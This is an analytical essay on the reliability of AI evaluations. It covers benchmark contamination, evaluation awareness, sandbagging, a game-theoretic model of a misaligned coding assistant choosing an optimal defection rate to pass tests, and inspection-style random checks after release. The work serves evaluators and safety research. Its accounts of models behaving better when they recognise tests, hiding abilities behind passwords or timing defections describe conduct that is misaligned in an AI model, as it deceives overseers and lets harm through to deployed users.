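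One likely reason is that researchers used the scores to compare ideas, not to reconstruct the answers. Similar models also make similar mistakes, which reduces the winner's curse, as in the example with 15% disagreement. Both reasons apply to language models too, so ordinary reuse of a benchmark may do less harm than in the worst case.

But the ImageNet result provides little evidence about contamination. The web text used to train a language model can include the test questions and their answers. The amount of contamination varies between developers, so it can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

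### Leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark with both leaks and faulty tests. Of the 500 problems, OpenAI audited 138 that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each audited problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that required details or extra functions that the problem statement didn't mention.

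That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If they were all unsolvable without extra information, a model without that information couldn't score above about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are together worth up to 6.2 points. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the problem statement didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which software version had introduced it.

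OpenAI then used GPT-5 to extract remembered details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with up to 15 turns of questioning per problem. All three reproduced parts of some solutions or problem descriptions. This targeted search proves that leaks exist, but it doesn't measure how much they raise scores. Because the faulty tests lower scores, even the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

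OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. However, it later audited that benchmark and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

### Measuring the inflation with new items

An evaluator can estimate the inflation by writing new items and comparing the model's scores on the old and new sets. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old items and would score 75% on new ones of equal difficulty. With 500 items in each set, the standard error of the difference is √((0.16 + 0.1875)/500), or 2.6 points, so the minimum detectable inflation is 7.4 points. Detecting the 5-point inflation takes about 1,100 items in each set. If there are only 500 old items, even an unlimited number of new ones isn't quite enough to detect it, because the old items may be easy by chance.

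Pairing also helps here if the evaluator rewrites each old item with different numbers or names, keeping its difficulty about the same. If the model gets different results on 15% of the pairs, the variance per pair is 0.15 − 0.05² = 0.1475, and about 460 pairs are enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. This design can miss part of the inflation, since a memorised method may also solve the rewritten item.

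The new items may also be harder, as in the ImageNet study. To correct for this, the evaluator can give both sets to a reference model whose training ended before the benchmark was published, and subtract its drop in score from the suspect model's drop. If the two models' differences are unrelated and equally variable, this doubles the number of pairs needed, to about 930. The reference model should be about as capable as the suspect model, because a small increase in difficulty can affect weak and strong models differently. For an old benchmark, such a model may not exist.

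### The cost of prevention

The main remedies work against different kinds of inflation:

| Remedy | Main cost | Leaked items | Choice of the best version | Training for the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden items | Secure testing | Prevents leaks while the items stay secret | No effect if developers see every score | Helps only if the format is secret too |
| Fresh items each round | Writing new items | Removes the bias | Removes it if only the chosen version takes the new test | No effect |
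| Limited feedback | Developers learn less from each test | No effect | Reduces the bias | Little effect |
| Pre-registered analysis | A reliable record of every version tested | No effect | Removes or corrects the bias | No effect |

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which began in July 2026, uses hidden test items. Outside experts supply unpublished data and a task, and developers volunteer their models for testing. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and aims for hundreds of tests (NIST, 2026). The first three concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks, because keeping a few datasets secret doesn't make them representative.

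Hidden items also need protection during the test. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their own models to Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. A developer could collect hidden items the same way if an evaluator sends them to the developer's server, so it is safer to run the model on the evaluator's own machines.

New test items are expensive to write. If each costs as much as 100 runs, writing a new 500-item test and running the winner on it costs as much as 50,500 runs, while testing all 27 versions on the old items costs 13,500. A cheaper option is to choose the winner on 250 of the existing items and score it on the other 250. This removes the winner's curse if the developer hasn't used the second half before, but it raises the standard error of the score from 2.2 to 3.2 points and makes the choice of winner less reliable.

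Limited feedback is mainly useful for making a hidden test last longer. It takes few resources to run, but a leaderboard with a 3-point step hides smaller improvements, even real ones.

*Pre-registration* means publishing the plan for a test before seeing the results. If the plan names a single version, the developer can't pick the best scorer afterwards. If it lists all 27, a Bonferroni correction widens the best scorer's interval from ±4.4 to ±7.0 points on 500 items, which is much less work than running a new test. But the correction is reliable only if the list is complete, and a developer can leave out private tests. Someone other than the developer therefore has to keep the record, which is a good argument for publishing every score on a leaderboard.

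None of these remedies does much about training for the test's format. To detect that, the evaluator needs a test of the same ability in a different form, preferably one the developer didn't know about during training. If a model improves by 20 points on the familiar test and by 5 on an equally sensitive unfamiliar one, most of its gain on the familiar test is probably specific to the format.

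## Systems that recognise the test

A test can also mislead if a language model detects signs of an evaluation, such as exam-style wording or an oddly tidy scenario, and behaves differently because of them. The results are then a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use, even if the items are new and the sample is large.

*Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to tell that it is being tested. Some systems behave better during tests than in ordinary use, for example by refusing harmful requests they would otherwise answer. *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance on a test. Better behaviour raises a safety score and sandbagging lowers a capability score, so both make a system look less dangerous than it is.

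None of the three implies another. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which Claude 3.7 was told that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. Its reasoning identified the situation as a test and included the option of answering wrongly to stay below 50%, but it submitted the correct answers. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) found that exam-like wording made GPT-OSS-20B reason at greater length about mathematics problems without making it consistently more accurate. A system can also behave better under test without recognising the test, if its safety training covered only requests worded like benchmark prompts. A model that underperforms everywhere unless it receives a secret password can hide an ability without distinguishing tests from real use.

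### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition by asking 12 models about 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether the transcript's purpose was to get a practical task done or to measure the model. The transcript's score is the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

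The main result is the *AUROC*, the chance that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, and the newest model did best within each company's family.

Questions that work well for one model can work badly for another, so Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best set for each model. Using the same set for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08. The scores also depended on which model had written the replies in the real conversations, which has nothing to do with whether a conversation is real. In an experiment where six models judged each other's transcripts, this accounted for 11.25% of the variance. Li and colleagues offer a correction but did not apply it to the range from 0.76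 to 0.89.

The mix of transcripts also helps the models a little. About 76% of the evaluation transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest in both sets are agent transcripts. A model that labelled every chat an evaluation and everything else real would reach an AUROC of 0.60.

Asking a model whether it was being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it considers the question unprompted. Developers often count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from AISI on two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so anyone who counted only mentions would have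 concluded that recognition was declining.

Reading a model's internal activations might avoid this problem, but it doesn't yet work reliably. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a pattern in the activations of six open models that partly separated evaluation prompts from real ones. But across individual prompts, its correlation with what the models wrote about being tested never exceeded 0.19.

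Donnelly and colleagues built a harder check. They trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to avoid mentioning the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of methods for reading the model's activations, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

The symbol appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU but on only 5.0% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and on 14.8% of real conversations. This suggests recognition varies widely between tests. The symbol probably misses some cases of recognition, though, since the original model's output had mentioned an evaluation on 14% of the HarmBench requests.

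### Does recognition change behaviour?

*SayDo* (2026), which tests whether models that control robots carry out hazardous tasks, found that 24% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's episodes were unsafe when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39% of its other episodes. This association doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because a blatantly dangerous task may both look like a test and lead the model to refuse, whether or not the suspicion affects its decision. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, but it still poured the chemical.

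An experiment can test whether a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated affects its behaviour by varying that suspicion while keeping the task the same. The literature that Donnelly and colleagues review gives mixed results. Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about evaluations, whereas Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which altering a model's internal representation of a test changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

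Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) links more compliance to a model's belief that a test measures capabilities, and Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it recognises that actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that different measures of awareness barely correlate. A single awareness rate therefore can't show how far a safety score is off, or in which direction.

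### A model of recognition

Suppose a system misbehaves only when it judges itself unobserved. Let a be the share of test cases that it recognises as tests, and b the share of deployment cases that it mistakes for tests. If it misbehaves with probability r whenever it takes a case for real use, its failure rate is r(1 − a) on the test and r(1 − b) in deployment. Dividing one by the other gives

test failure rate = deployment failure rate × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

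If the system recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of deployment cases for tests, the test shows only a ninth of the true failure rate. A deployment rate of 1% then appears as 0.11%, so ruling it out with 95% confidence takes about 2,700 clean trials instead of 299. The table gives the number for other combinations:

| Tests recognised | Deployment cases taken for tests | Clean trials to rule out a 1% deployment rate |
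|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 299 |
| 67% | 10% | about 830 |
| 90% | 10% | about 2,700 |
| 98.9% | 5.38% | about 25,800 |
| 100% | any share below 100% | no number is enough |

The 67% roughly corresponds to an AUROC of 0.89, the best in EvalDetectBench, if both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.2, when asked directly, labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. It relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. Because the model was asked to identify tests, these figures probably overstate how often it notices a test while working on it.

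When a, the share of test cases the system recognises, is close to 100%, a small error in a greatly changes the number of trials needed. Raising a from 98% to 99% doubles the number of trials. If a system recognises every test case in a pilot, the share it misses could be zero, so the evaluator can't say how many trials would be enough.

The formula assumes that the system never misbehaves in cases it takes for tests, that it is equally likely to misbehave in all other cases, and that it judges each case separately. The last assumption is easy to violate because the items in a benchmark usually share a format. If the system has a 90% chance of recognising the whole benchmark at once, it will get through without a failure at least 90% of the time, however many items there are. The evaluator would need 29 independently designed tests to bring the chance that the system recognises all of them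 below 5%.

Complete restraint in recognised tests, on the other hand, is a pessimistic assumption. Suppose the system still misbehaves in those cases, but at a fraction s of its usual rate. The ratio between the test and deployment rates becomes

(1 − a + sa) / (1 − b + sb)

In the SayDo data, s would be 24/39, or 0.62, if suspicion caused the whole difference. Ruling out a 1% deployment rate would then take about 440 clean trials for a system that recognised 90% of tests and mistook deployment for a test 10% of the time. It would take only about 490 even for a system that recognised every test and never mistook deployment for one.

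Sandbagging works the same way in the other direction. If a system can solve 80% of a set of dangerous tasks, but recognises 90% of them as tests and solves only 40% of those, it will score 44%. This is under a limit of 50%, and adding items only narrows the interval around 44%.

### The evaluation game

The recognition model takes the system's failure rate as given, but a system that pursues a goal might choose the rate to suit the test. Kovařík and colleagues study this with a game. A company runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 uses only if it never *defects*, meaning that it writes insecure code, during testing. The company believes there is a 50% chance that the assistant is *misaligned*, meaning here that it prefers to defect once deployed.

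The usual argument for testing assumes that an assistant defects at the same rate in tests as in real use, which may not hold if it can recognise tests. If a misaligned assistant defects 1% of the time in both, it passes 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a clean result is almost conclusive. If it can always tell tests from real use, it complies in every test and defects in all 10,000 uses. A clean result then provides no evidence, and the probability of misalignment stays at its prior value of 50%.

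Now suppose it can't tell them apart and doesn't remember earlier cases, so it has to defect with the same probability p everywhere. In the simplest version it gains 1 from each defection in deployment and nothing from complying or from not being deployed. Its expected gain is the chance of passing times the number of defections if deployed:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

Raising p increases defections after deployment but lowers the chance of passing. The expected number of defections peaks when 1 − p = 1,000p, so the best rate is p = 1/1,001. The assistant then passes with probability (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, and defects about 10 times if deployed, so the expected number of defections is about 3.7. Kovařík and colleagues report the same 37% and 10 defections.

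| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Defections if deployed | Expected defections | Probability of misalignment after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects 1% of the time | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004 | 0.004% |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| Can't tell tests from use | 37% | 10 | 3.7 | 27% |

Indistinguishable tests are therefore useful mainly because they make the assistant defect less often. With 2,000 tests, the assistant's best defection rate falls to 1/2,001. It would still pass 37% of the time, so the larger test doesn't catch more misaligned systems, but it would defect only about 5 times if deployed, which halves the harm.

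The numbers depend heavily on the payoffs. If complying in deployment is worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as defecting, it does best by never defecting. If complying instead leaves it worse off by a thousandth of the value of defecting, its best defection rate doubles to about 1 in 500 and its chance of passing falls to about 14%. The game therefore shows how a strategic system could respond to testing, but it can't be used to predict how often a real one would defect.

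Recognition can also be partial. Suppose 5% of real uses contain a sign that no test could imitate, while all other uses look the same as tests. An assistant that defects only when it sees such a sign will pass any number of tests without having to recognise them, and then defect about 500 times in 10,000 real uses. If instead only some tests contain a recognisable sign, its absence makes real use more likely. The assistant may then defect when it sees no sign, and a larger test can catch it because some test cases also lack the sign.

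### Random checks after release

Once a system is in use, its operator can check a random sample of what it does. Economists study such checks with *inspection games*, in which an inspector decides whether to check and the other side decides whether to break a rule. The other side's decision resembles the one in Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which a would-be offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment.

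Suppose the system gains 1 unit by breaking the rule and loses 20 if caught. If the inspector checks 5% of cases, the expected loss equals the gain. Suppose also that the inspector loses 1 unit per check and gains 10 per catch, so checking is worthwhile only if the system breaks the rule more than 10% of the time. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice: if the system always complied, the inspector would have no reason to check, and without checks the system would always break the rule. In equilibrium, the inspector checks a random 5% of cases and the system breaks the rule in a random 10%.

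Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive this kind of equilibrium for a model that solves problems and another that audits it. They warn that stronger penalties also weaken the incentive to audit. In the example, doubling the penalty to 40 halves the checking rate to 2.5% and leaves the violation rate at 10%. The violation rate depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards, so reducing the cost of each check lowers it.

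An operator can do better by committing to a rate of checks in advance. If it must check 6% of cases whatever it expects to find, a system facing the penalty of 20 would lose by breaking the rule. A regulator should therefore fix the rate rather than let the operator check less when everything looks fine.

Random checks also limit the harm from a system that passed its tests by recognising them. Suppose the operator checks each use with a probability of 5% and withdraws the assistant after the first defection it finds. Each defection has a 1 in 20 chance of being caught, so the expected number is at most 20, whatever the assistant's strategy. Without checks, the fully aware assistant defected 10,000 times. The limit of 20 holds only if the operator checks immediately, the assistant can't predict which uses the operator will check, and the check always recognises insecure code. If the check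 misses half the defections, the limit doubles to 40. If the assistant can find a kind of harm that the check never recognises, there is no limit.

### Two sandbaggers among five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find models that hide their abilities. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to imitate a weaker model on some tasks unless the input contained a password. One of these, Cedar, underperformed broadly, while the other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The remaining three models were benign, but two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how many there were.

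In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It read transcripts, tried prompts that might bring out hidden abilities, and used *probes* to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. The team correctly flagged Oak as sandbagging but misclassified the other four models. It gave each of the three benign models a probability of more than 90% of sandbagging, and the only model it considered fit for deployment was Cedar, which was sandbagging. The success with Oak was partly luck, because the team's strongest suspicion concerned a reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging.

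In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations per task. It now caught Cedar and cleared one benign model, but it became less suspicious of Oak and still wrongly flagged the other two:

| | Sandbaggers flagged | Benign models flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Phase 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

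Coin flips would give 2.5 correct verdicts on average. The counts are too small to estimate a detection rate, since the Wilson interval for one success out of two is 9% to 91%. But they show that a capable team can fail badly and that false alarms are as much of a problem as misses. One misleading test was tic-tac-toe, which the small reference model almost never lost, making larger benign models seem to be holding back.

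Training was much better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Later analysis showed that a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also raised the scores of some benign models, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to measure what the model can do can report the higher score without that proof.

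The demonstration has to come from the same kind of task, because training on other tasks didn't work. This could be difficult for a dangerous task that nobody can demonstrate safely. Taylor and colleagues also caution that models with a trained-in password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being trained to. But models that write out their reasoning about sandbagging might be easier to catch than the password-locked models, which wrote no such reasoning.

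### What the responses change

More realistic tests lower a, the share of tests that a system recognises. If better scenarios reduce it from 90% to 50%, the number of clean trials needed in the earlier example falls from about 2,700 to 540. Some suspicion does no harm, however. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses records of AISI's own work with a coding agent to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A task that looks like a test will also look like one in deployment, so it raises both a and b. If a and b are equal, they cancel out and the test failure rate is correct. Evaluators should therefore start by removing artificial features of the environment, such as files or tools that no real user would have.

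*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the developer's model mentioned a test during safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. It found similar rates except on attempts to get around the model's safeguards. This comparison is useful for spotting unrealistic tests, but it misses any cases where the model recognised a test without mentioning it.

Tests drawn from real use bring a close to b directly. OpenAI's simulated deployments keep the opening of a real conversation and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled these conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the 5.38% rate for real production conversations. Even if the rate was 14%, the top of that range, ruling out a 1% failure rate would take only about 330 trials without a failure.

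The method can still be wrong for other reasons. One behaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, was 21 times as common in deployment as predicted. OpenAI attributes this mainly to differences between the test software and the production software. The method also can't replace capability tests, because ordinary conversations contain few requests that would reveal a dangerous capability.

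Stronger elicitation changes how a system behaves when it recognises a test, but doesn't affect whether it recognises one. This suits capability tests, where evaluators want the highest score the model can reach. It is less suitable for safety tests, because training a model to behave differently changes the behaviour evaluators want to measure. Hua and colleagues, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, instead adjusted a model's activations to make it act as if it were deployed, which reduced behaviour they had trained it to show only in evaluations. This lowers a in the formula, but without a reliable way to read recognition from activations, evaluators can't easily confirm that it has worked on another model.

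Monitoring after release measures the deployment rate directly, so the evaluator doesn't need to know a or b. It finds failures only after they have happened, which is acceptable for minor harms but not for irreversible ones. It may also make deployment safer. A system that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is watching will do so less often if it expects random checks, because b rises.

### Are present systems strategic enough?

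Much of this may seem too pessimistic about current models, since none is known to calculate its best defection rate and they often act inconsistently on what they notice. Claude 3.7 considered sandbagging but decided against it, and the robot controller suspected it was being tested but still failed. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge the view that researchers should wait for stronger evidence before making such behaviour a priority.

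A system can defeat a test without any strategic reasoning. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode. In an experiment with simulated organisms, researchers tried to prevent fast replication by measuring it during particular test periods. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time. Training could likewise favour models that behave well only on inputs resembling the tests, even if their reasoning never mentions a test. Waiting for clear evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is risky because a model that did it successfully would leave little evidence.

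The objection does affect how large a correction makes sense today. The requirement of 25,800 clean trials assumes that models show complete restraint whenever they recognise a test, and present models don't. But the next model could show more restraint, so evaluators should measure it in each new model. They can run the same tasks in two versions, one with clear signs of a test and one without, and compare the failure rates. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment, telling the model that it was under evaluation raised the share of HarmBench answers with the symbol from 5% to 94%, which suggests that such signs can have a large effect. Detecting a difference as large as the one in SayDo, 24% against 39%, takes only about 150 episodes of each version.
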